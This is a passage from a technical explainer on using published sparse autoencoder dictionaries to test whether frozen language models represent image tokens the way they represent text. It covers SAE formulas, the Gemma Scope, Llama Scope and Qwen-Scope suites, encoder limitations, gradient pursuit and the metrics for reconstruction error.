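# Pre-trained sparse autoencoders as fixed probes of a language model's representations

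## Sparse autoencoders and language models that accept images

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal vectors of a larger one. It learns many thousands of directions and reconstructs each vector as a sum of a few of them. When the larger network is a language model, many of the directions correspond to something a person can name, such as keyboard shortcuts, Chinese text or Brexit. The full set of directions for one layer of one model is called a dictionary.

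Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, but anyone can apply a published one to new vectors, including those from inputs other than text, mainly images. Engineers can attach an image encoder to a language model without changing the language model's weights, so that patches of a photograph pass through the same layers as words. The autoencoder then serves as a fixed probe. If it reconstructs the image vectors accurately from few directions, and the labels on those directions fit the picture, the model probably represents the image in much the same way as text.

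### Inside the language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The vector then goes through a stack of layers (32 in that model), each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP part, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at each position is a running total of the original embedding and all the outputs added so far.

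This running total is the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is an activation vector. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck between earlier layers and all later ones. A large error in the stream significantly harms the model's predictions, while a large error in a single attention or MLP output does limited damage because that output is only a small fraction of the stream.

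The obvious way to find out what a vector holds would be to go through individual neurons and see what sets each one off. This mostly fails, because single neurons respond in contexts that have nothing to do with each other. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual explanation, superposition: the model encodes more features than the layer has dimensions, and it does so by giving them directions that are not at right angles. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, break the hypothesis into four claims:

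- An activation vector is a combination of independent, interpretable features.
- Each feature is a direction, and the length along it gives the feature's strength.
- Only a few features are active at any one time.
- There are more features than dimensions.

The geometry of high-dimensional spaces makes the last claim possible. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more at nearly right angles. He and colleagues placed 32,768 random directions in such a space and found that the closest pair had a cosine similarity of 0.09, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. With 131,072 directions, the closest pair's similarity was only 0.10. Overlaps that small do little harm as long as few features are active together, which is why the third claim matters.

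He and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful framework and cite both work that modifies it and counterexamples from recurrent networks, which can store sequences non-linearly. SAEs are built on the assumption that all four claims hold. Where the claims are false, an SAE will still return a decomposition, but the model may not use it.

### What an SAE computes

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation vector of $n$ numbers. In the notation of Lieberum and colleagues, an encoder turns it into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}$ of $M$ numbers, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

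$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are learned matrices, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ are learned constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries of $\mathbf{f}$ to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $\mathbf{d}_1, \dots, \mathbf{d}_M$, are the dictionary's directions, so the second formula is equivalent to $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i \mathbf{d}_i$. SAE researchers mostly use "feature" to mean one direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ together with its strength $f_i$ on the current token.

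For training, researchers run a large amount of text through the frozen language model, collect the activation vectors at one layer, and adjust the SAE's matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that use too many features, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE trades for a sparser code. The penalty is necessary because an unconstrained network with many more features than dimensions could copy its input perfectly without learning features that explain it.

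SAEs commonly encourage sparsity in one of three ways. The earliest SAEs used ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, and penalized the sum of the feature strengths, $S(\mathbf{f}) = \sum_i f_i$ (the L1 penalty). This penalty grows with the strength of the active features as well as their number, so training also weakens features that should be active.

TopK SAEs drop the penalty and train on reconstruction error alone. They keep the $K$ largest entries of $\mathbf{f}$ and set the rest to zero. On Llama-3.1-8B, He et al. found that TopK cut the number of active features from around 150 to 50 with reconstruction as good or better, and they attributed the gain partly to eliminating shrinkage.

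JumpReLU gives every feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i > 0$:

$$\sigma(z_i) = z_i \, H(z_i - \theta_i), \qquad S(\mathbf{f}) = \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0$$

Here $z_i$ is the encoder's raw score for feature $i$, and $H$ is 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise. A score above the threshold stays unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. $\lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0$, or L0, is the number of non-zero entries. Because this count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so Lieberum and colleagues train the thresholds with an approximate gradient.

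Suppose three features have raw scores of 0.3, 2 and 5. ReLU keeps all three. TopK with $K = 1$ keeps only the 5, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 keeps the 2 and the 5.

The choice between TopK and JumpReLU matters a good deal for probing. A TopK SAE uses $K$ features on practically any input, so the number of active features reveals almost nothing about an unfamiliar one. With JumpReLU, the number can vary. He et al. make it variable in their TopK SAEs by replacing the TopK rule after training with a threshold, set so that $K$ features are active on average. With this threshold, the average rose from 50 to 55 on documents eight times longer than those in training.

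### Where the labels come from

After training, the features are identified only by number. To name one, researchers search a body of text for the passages that activate it most and ask a language model what the passages have in common. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) give an unusually complete description of this procedure in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*. They ran 1.7 million sentences through SmolLM2, a small open model, and kept the 16 strongest contexts for each of 36,864 features. They then gave each set to GPT5-mini with the activating tokens marked and told it to be "concise but not too vague". It labeled one feature as references to keyboard keys and shortcut notations, and another as decorative symbols that mark menus and list items.

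He et al. had GPT-4o grade each feature on its 20 strongest contexts, from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). When they graded a subset by hand, their grades agreed with GPT-4o's and put about 10% of features in the lowest class. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) uses a stricter test, in which a model is given the finished description and a shuffled list of passages and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature.

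These procedures describe a feature from its strongest activations and don't examine what it does when it activates more weakly, a weakness He and colleagues acknowledge in their own procedure. The title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises a more serious doubt about the scores.

Most people see these descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom announced in March 2024 as a platform for SAE research. It hosts interactive demonstrations of the Gemma Scope dictionaries, with dashboards for individual features. The descriptions come from text, which matters for work on images. When a feature labelled "dogs" is active on a patch of a photograph, the label describes the text passages that activate the feature, and nobody has checked it against pictures.

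### The public dictionaries

Few groups have the resources to train SAEs for a whole model. Lieberum and colleagues report that training Gemma Scope used more than 20% as much computing as training GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of disk space for stored activations. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs counting the versions at different sparsity levels.

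Three other large suites have followed. In October 2024, He and colleagues at Fudan University and two Shanghai institutes released 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models. In May 2026, the Qwen team published *Qwen-Scope* (2026), with 14 groups of SAEs for seven models. The table lists the SAEs for the residual stream. "Base" means the model after pretraining on raw text, and "instruction-tuned" means the version trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation.

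| Suite | Language model | Version | Layers | Features per dictionary | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | base | all 26 | 16K and 65K; 1M at three layers | JumpReLU |
| | Gemma 2 9B | base | all 42 | 16K and 131K; 1M at three layers | JumpReLU |
| | Gemma 2 9B | instruction-tuned | 9, 20, 31 | 16K and 131K | JumpReLU |
| | Gemma 2 27B | base | 10, 22, 34 | 131K | JumpReLU |
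| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | base | all 32 | 32K and 128K | TopK, converted to a threshold |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | both | all | 16K and 256K; up to 1M at four layers | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 35B-A3B | base | all | 32K to 128K | TopK, 50 or 100 |
| | Qwen3.5 27B | instruction-tuned | all 64 | 80K | TopK, 50 or 100 |

The width of a dictionary affects how specific its labels can be. In the 128K dictionary for layer 15 of Llama, He and colleagues found a feature that is active only on Brexit. The nearest match in the 32K dictionary was a general feature for historical movements.

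All four suites were trained on text. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens from the same distribution as the pretraining text of the first Gemma models. The Qwen team sampled its in-house pretraining data, while He and colleagues used SlimPajama, a public dataset. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs for the base Gemma 3 models on text similar to Gemma 3's pretraining text. For the instruction-tuned versions, they fine-tuned those SAEs on conversations made up of user prompts from two open datasets and replies from the Gemma models.

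The makers also left some vectors out of the training data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope exclude the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text, and that Qwen-Scope filters out activations with very large norms without giving the exact threshold. Such outliers often occur at the first token of a sequence. There is no particular reason to expect a fixed SAE to reconstruct the kinds of vectors left out of its training, and an image vector might be one of them.

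These suites were still the standard ones in late 2026. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November, tested 44 released SAEs from the two Gemma suites, Llama Scope and an older OpenAI set for GPT-2, plus six from Qwen-Scope. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation lists the second suite as current and the first as still available for Gemma 2. Qwen-Scope covers only one instruction-tuned model, Qwen3.5 27B. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has since added SAEs, trained on the open FineWeb-Edu dataset, for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models at 1.7B, 4B and 8B.

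### How an image enters the model

A language model's embedding table has no entries for images, so a vision encoder and an adapter supply the vectors. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each. Many models use CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The adapter, also called a projector, then maps each vector to one of the size that the language model takes as input. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, write the encoder's vector for patch $i$ as $\mathbf{v}_i$ and the resulting image token as $\mathbf{p}_i = \text{proj}(\mathbf{v}_i)$, which need not equal the embedding of any word. They describe the language model's input as a single sequence, with the image tokens first and the ordinary text embeddings after them. The layers process both kinds alike. Each image token has its own residual stream, which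 every layer adds to, and the text tokens that follow can draw on it through attention. An SAE for layer $\ell$ takes the state of that stream after layer $\ell$ as its input.

To train the adapter, engineers feed the model an image and its caption, measure how badly the model predicts the caption, and pass the error back through the language model to the adapter. This calculation uses the language model's weights but need not change them.

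Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, asked how simple the adapter could be. Their method, LiMBeR, connects a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model with a single linear layer. The language model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was not trained on images. They compared three encoders whose training included different amounts of language: CLIP (full captions), NF-ResNet50 (category labels) and BEIT (images alone, trained to fill in masked patches).

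With CLIP, the linear adapter scored 43.9 on the captioning benchmark NoCaps, by a measure that compares generated captions with human ones. A version of MAGMA, an earlier system, that the researchers trained with the same encoder and language model but with tuning on both sides scored 38.7. NF-ResNet50 reached 28.5 and BEIT 18.9, while encoders with random weights managed about 5. On photographs of animals, the caption named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with NF-ResNet50 and 13% with BEIT. But when BEIT's captions named the wrong animal, it was about as closely related to the right one as in CLIP's errors. A linear map can evidently carry broad visual properties into a language model even from an encoder trained without any text.

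Exact categories seem to require language, or at least labels, somewhere in the encoder's training. The best evidence is that further training BEIT on image classification raised its score from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's, with no change of architecture. Krojer and colleagues saw a similar pattern with newer models and a three-layer adapter. Captions scored on a ten-point scale averaged 6.8 for the two encoders trained with language and 4.4 for DINOv2, which was trained without it.

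Merullo and colleagues caution that the encoders supplied very different numbers of image tokens, from 2 for NF-ResNet50 to 196 for BEIT. They also note that a language model may recognise a beach and then mention a sandcastle because of word associations learned in training, rather than because the picture shows one. A further limit for work with SAEs is that the caption is produced after the final layer. It shows that usable information got through, but not at which layer the image tokens began to resemble text, or whether they ever did.

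Most vision-language models also train the language model. The pattern comes from LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which connects CLIP ViT-L/14 to the language model Vicuna through a linear adapter. In the first stage, Liu, Li and colleagues trained only the adapter, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second, they trained the adapter and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions about images, which GPT-4 had written from captions and object positions without access to the images. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the linear adapter with a two-layer MLP and used a higher-resolution encoder. *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models* (2025) calls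 the two-stage scheme standard.

The second stage makes it harder to interpret results from a pre-trained SAE because it changes the weights that produced the SAE's training data. If the SAE then reconstructs activations on image tokens poorly, the cause could be the images or the new weights.

The second stage can train the adapter alone and keep the language model frozen. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), a survey, reports that this was enough for LLaVA's chat demonstration, although it took longer. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues kept the language model frozen in both stages so that they could use Gemma Scope as a probe. They connected CLIP ViT-L/14 to Gemma-2-2b-it, the instruction-tuned 2B model, through a linear adapter, and placed 256 image tokens directly after the start-of-text token.

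The finished model was usable but limited. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, it was right 72.6% of the time, against 69.2% for the first LLaVA and 87% for LLaVA-1.5. On GQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes, it scored 39.6% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 62%. Freezing probably accounts for only part of that gap, since both LLaVA models have 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion. Gemma Scope covers only the base version of the 2B model, so Venhoff and colleagues used its SAEs to probe the instruction-tuned version. The SAEs were not an exact match for that model because instruction tuning had changed its weights, even though the image training left them unchanged.

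## Why a fixed dictionary can stand for an unchanged model's features

While a language model's weights stay unchanged, each of its layers is a fixed function. Layer 13 computes the same output whenever it gets the same vectors at every position, whether they came from words or from patches of a photograph. An SAE trained on text at layer 12 has a dictionary of directions that text produces there. If an image token's vector at layer 12 is close to a sum of a few of those directions, the later layers are probably receiving input much like what they receive from text, and the directions' labels suggest what that input represents.

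Venhoff and colleagues describe their SAEs as a "snapshot" of the language model's learned features. Because the model was frozen, the adapter had to map images into its existing representation. Retraining the model on images would weaken the argument, because the feature directions could change. They also call their SAEs "perfectly aligned" with the model, which is a little too strong because the model's base and instruction-tuned versions differ.

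The argument needs three premises:

- The dictionary covers most of what the model represents at that layer.
- A vector close to a sparse, non-negative sum of features affects later layers as a text vector would.
- A description based on text stays accurate when the feature is active on another kind of input.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Coverage is incomplete even on text. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. For the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, the map predicted 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. An error this predictable suggests that the SAEs mostly miss some whole regions of activation space.

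Larger dictionaries remove only part of the reconstruction error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the part of the error that no linear map could predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, with the number of active features held fixed. Larger SAEs also did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. When Engels and colleagues added either the linearly predictable part of the error or the rest back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part added.

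A dictionary can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three, including JumpReLU, recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

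This matters for images because "frequent" here means frequent in text. The later layers may respond well to a direction that is rare in text, and it may be common in image tokens. A high reconstruction error on an image token is therefore weak evidence that the model can't interpret that token. A low error is more informative, provided the SAE achieved it with few features.

### Why the code has to be sparse

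Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream, and the smaller Gemma Scope dictionaries have 16,384 features. Any 2,304 linearly independent directions can reproduce any vector exactly if their coefficients can be negative. SAE features can't have negative strengths, but every vector is still a non-negative sum of at most 2,304 of the dictionary's directions, or 14% of them, unless all 16,384 lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. With that many features active, we would learn nothing about the input from a perfect reconstruction.

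Now suppose that only $K$ features can be active. For a particular set $S$ of $K$ features, the SAE can produce the vectors

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad f_i > 0$$

The nonnegative combinations of any $K$ dictionary directions form a cone with at most $K$ dimensions. There are an enormous number of possible sets of $K$ directions, but with $K = 60$ each cone is a very thin slice of a 2,304-dimensional space, and most vectors aren't near any of these cones. A rough calculation suggests that if the dictionary's directions and the target vector were all random, the best single feature would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with the target and explain less than 1% of its squared length. The best 60 would explain between a fifth and a third.

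Sparsity also makes the choice of features meaningful. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that when a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, infinitely many codes produce the same vector. If negative strengths were allowed, one could change Gemma's code along at least 14,080 independent directions without changing the reconstruction. Without sparsity, there is therefore no single answer to which features are "in" the vector.

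Restricting the code to $K$ features can restore one, if the dictionary is well behaved. A standard sufficient condition is the restricted isometry property, which requires that for some $\delta$ below 1

$$(1-\delta)\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{h} \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert_2^2$$

for every code $\mathbf{h}$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. The difference between two codes with $K$ features each has at most $2K$ non-zero entries. If the codes differ, the left-hand inequality keeps their reconstructions apart.

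In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that recovery of the true code began to work when the number of dimensions exceeded about $2K \ln(M/K)$, where $K$ is the number of active features and $M$ is the size of the dictionary. For 2,304 dimensions and 16,384 features, the limit is about 285 active features. The limit for a real dictionary is probably lower, since trained dictionaries contain features that nearly duplicate or oppose each other. As a rough guide, 60 active features on an image token could be a meaningful decomposition, but 1,000 almost certainly aren't.

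Even a sparse fit needs to be compared with a baseline, because random directions can also explain much of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, freezing the dictionary's directions at random values and training only the rest of the SAE. With 160 of 73,728 features active, these SAEs still explained 58% of the variance in text activations, compared with 85% for a normally trained JumpReLU SAE. Real activations are much easier to approximate than random vectors, presumably because they vary mostly along a limited number of dimensions. An explained variance of 58% on image tokens might therefore seem good but would only match what random directions achieve on text.

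### Missing directions and failed encoders

When an SAE reconstructs an image token badly, the dictionary may lack a direction that the vector contains, or the encoder may fail to find a good sparse code that exists.

The second possibility comes from how SAEs save computation. Finding the best sparse code for a vector is a search problem, and an SAE replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a threshold, trained to give good codes on average. Statisticians call this amortised inference, and they call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal sparse code for every activation.

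O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that when two or more features can be active at once, the standard encoder can't recover every code that a search could in principle recover. For example, with three features in a two-dimensional space and up to two active at once, the encoder computes three scores, each a linear function of the same two numbers. The scores therefore can't vary independently, and applying a threshold to each one separately can't fix this, so the encoder must get some valid combinations of features wrong.

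O'Neill and colleagues compared encoding methods in an experiment with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features. They gave every method the true dictionary, so any errors came from the encoding. A more complex encoder matched the true codes nearly 10% better than the standard one, and a search that started from the SAE's code did best.

The encoder's training data add a further problem for foreign vectors. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) gives an example, using the same language model and SAE suite as Venhoff and colleagues. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues made one for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) by averaging the differences between layer 14 activations on contrasting prompts. When they passed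 it through the SAE, the strongest features were number 4888, at 95.0, and number 15603, at 36.3. A vector of zeros produced the same two strongest features, at 89.1 and 35.9.

The SAE's readings mostly reflected its own encoder offsets. Text activations at this layer all share certain components, which the offsets cancel. Subtracting one activation from another removes these components and leaves a much shorter vector, so the offsets had nothing to cancel. Scaling the vector up to a normal length didn't help because it couldn't restore the shared components.

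A fixed encoder could activate the wrong features on an image token, especially in early layers, even if its dictionary describes that token quite well. Engineers train the adapter to produce useful captions and answers, which doesn't require its output to contain the components that all text activations share. This failure isn't inevitable, though, because image tokens aren't differences between activations.

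### Gradient pursuit

One can separate the two causes by keeping the dictionary, discarding the encoder and searching for a code directly. Lewis Smith describes this method, called inference-time optimisation, in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024). Finding the best sparse code is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods are greedy.

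The simplest method is matching pursuit, which picks the feature that aligns best with the vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. It never revises a strength once set, which can leave errors. Suppose a vector is exactly $\mathbf{d}_1 + 2\mathbf{d}_2$, where both directions have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.6. Matching pursuit picks $\mathbf{d}_2$ first and gives it a strength of 2.6 instead of 2, because $\mathbf{d}_1$ partly points the same way. It then gives $\mathbf{d}_1$ a strength of 0.64 instead of 1 and stops after two features. Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects this by refitting all the chosen strengths after every step, but the exact refit runs poorly on the chips used for language models.

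Gradient pursuit replaces the exact refit with a single well-chosen adjustment. Starting with all strengths at zero, each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the remainder $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} - \sum_i f_i \mathbf{d}_i$.
2. Find the feature with the largest inner product $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}$ and add it to the chosen set $S$.
3. For every feature in $S$, set $g_i = \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}$. This is the direction in which changing the strengths reduces the error fastest.
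4. Compute $\mathbf{c} = \sum_{i \in S} g_i \mathbf{d}_i$ and add $\alpha g_i$ to each strength, where $\alpha = (\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{r}) / (\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{c})$ is the step size that reduces the error most.
5. Set any negative strength to zero.

Gradient pursuit activates at most $K$ features in $K$ steps, so its error can be compared with the encoder's at the same $K$. If gradient pursuit does much better, the encoder missed a good sparse code. If both do badly, the dictionary probably lacks the direction, though a greedy search can also miss a good code. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) nevertheless treats the result of gradient pursuit as a practical upper bound on what an encoder could achieve.

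On text, the encoder accounts for only a small part of the reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues used gradient pursuit in place of the encoder with Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, keeping the same number of active features as the original SAEs. The unexplained variance fell by only 3–5%.

Unfamiliar inputs could be different, and the best evidence on them comes from simulations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on some combinations of known features and tested them on held-out combinations. Replacing the encoder with an iterative search over the same dictionary made no meaningful difference. When the same search used the true dictionary, a simple classifier on the resulting codes was about 97% accurate on the held-out combinations. The SAEs had learned substantially wrong directions, which no search could correct. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders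 as natural gradient flow* (2026) also describes the learned directions as a limit on what better inference can do, but cites some gains from better inference on the small language model Pythia-160M.

Neither result settles the question for image tokens, which may differ from text in much more than how they combine familiar features. Venhoff and colleagues calculated reconstruction error with the trained encoder, so their error figures combine both causes. Running gradient pursuit on the same tokens would separate the two with little compute.

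One reason not to use the search everywhere is that a powerful search may find "features" the network doesn't use. Smith repeats this concern from researchers at Anthropic, who think the network is unlikely to run an iterative algorithm to read its own activations. He thinks the risk is smaller when the dictionary comes from an ordinary SAE. Still, for one feature he examined, the search and the encoder agreed closely when the feature was strongly active and hardly at all when it was weakly active. An interpretation that relies on weakly active features therefore also depends on which method is used.

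### Text descriptions on other inputs

A feature is active whenever its encoder score passes a threshold, and many different vectors can produce a high score. The feature's description covers only the ones that came up in text. Mayne and colleagues found a case where this misleads. Feature 14004 was active on prompts that opposed corrigibility, so a steering vector for corrigibility pointed away from it. The SAE can't represent negative strengths, so it gave the feature a strength of zero. But the direction of feature 3517 is nearly opposite to that of 14004 (cosine similarity −0.82), so the steering vector pointed towards 3517. The SAE marked 3517 as active, although it was rarely active on any of the prompts used to make the vector. Someone reading the labels would have looked for a concept that had little to do with the vector.

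Gradient pursuit doesn't solve this, because its strengths can't be negative either. Allowing negative strengths creates a different problem, because "less of 14004" and "more of 3517" could then both describe nearly the same vector.

There is a decent argument that strong features keep their meaning, though. If the direction for "dogs" makes up a large share of an image token, the later layers receive a large component that they otherwise receive from text about dogs, so the label is at least a reasonable guess about the component's effect. This argument requires the direction to be present in the vector, which a high score alone doesn't guarantee. A label therefore deserves more trust when the token is well reconstructed.

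### Resemblance and use

Even if an image token passes every test so far, with a low error, few active features and labels that fit, the model may not treat it like text. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested a similar case in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* by building vectors directly out of SAE features. These vectors fit the dictionary perfectly because each one is a sparse, non-negative sum of its features.

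One experiment moved a real activation at an early layer of GPT-2 small in steps towards a target and recorded the step at which the final layer's output changed most sharply. An earlier change means the model is more sensitive to that direction. The change came at step 41 on average when the target was another real activation, and at step 52 when it was a random point with the same overall statistics. When the target was a sum of features that were individually about as common as the real ones, the change came at step 50, only slightly earlier than for random points. It came at step 43 when the features were also chosen so that the angles between them resembled those in real activations.

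The size of the difference depends on the measure. When Giglemiani and colleagues measured steps as a share of the distance to the target, the two kinds of artificial vector gave similar results, and both still fell short of real activations. In a second test, small disturbances to a real activation had little effect on the output, as if the model corrected for noise, but even the better artificial vectors lacked much of this stability. The experiments used one early layer of a small model, so the numbers may not carry over to Gemma. But the results refute the strong form of the premise, since they show that a vector can be an exact sparse sum of the right kind of features and still not behave like a real activation. Which features occur together also matters, and reconstruction error doesn't measure that.

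The size of an error is also a poor guide to its effects. Lieberum and colleagues point out that unexplained variance doesn't measure how the error changes the model's predictions. In a dispute reviewed by Engels and colleagues, early tests found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction damaged predictions more than a random change of the same size. Later work found that this effect disappeared when the comparison was a change in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Either way, errors of equal size can have very different effects, and a small error on an image token might contain what the model needs to answer a question.

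Finally, a good fit describes only one vector at one position, and the model may never use the information in it. An image token could contain a clear "dogs" direction that attention never carries to a later text token, and the answer would then be the same without it. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

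## How reconstruction error, active features and descriptions are measured

At each layer, a fixed SAE provides three measurements of an image token: how badly the SAE reconstructs it, how many features the SAE uses, and whether the strongest features' descriptions fit the picture. Venhoff and colleagues used all three. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) also used them in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* when testing VISTA, which trains the adapter to keep the SAE's error on image tokens low. Error and feature count both depend on the length of the token's vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which is often much greater for image tokens than for text tokens.

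### From an image to a curve

Venhoff and colleagues took 5,000 examples from the LLaVA-1.5 instruction data, each with an image, a question and an answer. The procedure for each example goes as follows:

1. Run the image and its text through the vision-language model, and store the residual stream at every position after every layer.
2. Write a text-only version of the example, which consists of the phrase "Consider the following information:", the answer, and then the question. Run it through the same language model and store its activations too.
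3. Pass each activation through the SAE for its layer, and record the squared error and the number of active features.
4. Average both numbers separately for the image tokens, the text tokens that accompany the image, and the tokens of the text-only version, leaving out the start-of-text token.

Plotting the averages against layer number gives one curve for each group. The text-only curve is the baseline, because that text passes through the same weights and contains the information needed to answer the question. The mismatch between the base model's SAEs and the instruction-tuned model is also present for text, so if it raises the error on image tokens, it probably raises the error on text too.

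### Formulas for error and active features

Let $\mathbf{x}_i^\ell$ be the state of image token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and let $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i^\ell$ be the SAE's reconstruction of it. With $N$ image tokens, the average reconstruction error is

$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \mathbf{x}_i^\ell - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i^\ell \rVert_2^2$$

The active fraction is the average number of non-zero entries in the encoder's code $\mathbf{f}_\ell$, divided by the dictionary size $M$:

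$$S_\ell = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \mathbf{f}_\ell(\mathbf{x}_i^\ell) \rVert_0$$

Both papers call $S_\ell$ "sparsity", although a higher value means a denser code.

Venhoff and colleagues' version of the second formula counts the non-zero entries of $\text{SAE}_\ell(\mathbf{x}_i^\ell)$, which they define as the reconstruction, but they clearly mean the encoder's code. A Gemma 2 2B reconstruction has 2,304 entries and almost none would be exactly zero, so with a 16,384-feature dictionary the formula as written would give about 0.14 for every token. Kravets and colleagues explicitly put the encoder in the formula.

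Active fractions are easier to interpret as counts. Kravets and colleagues report fractions of 0.0048 for text and 0.0042 for a set of clipart, sketches, paintings and infographics, using an adapter trained with VISTA. In the 16,384-feature dictionaries they use for Gemma, these are about 79 and 69 active features, well below the rough limit of 285 (a fraction of 0.017) given earlier for a meaningful code. In the 32,768-feature dictionaries they use for Llama, 0.0048 would be about 157 features, so the same fraction can mean a different number of active features in different dictionaries.

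Both papers call the error mean squared error, which is ambiguous. Most software averages the squared differences over the entries of each vector, while the formula above adds them up. For Gemma 2 2B, the sum is 2,304 times the average. The values in the same table, 6.92 for text and 6.49 for images, can be compared with each other, but not with another paper's values unless both papers used the same convention.

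Dividing by the variance avoids this problem. The fraction of variance unexplained is

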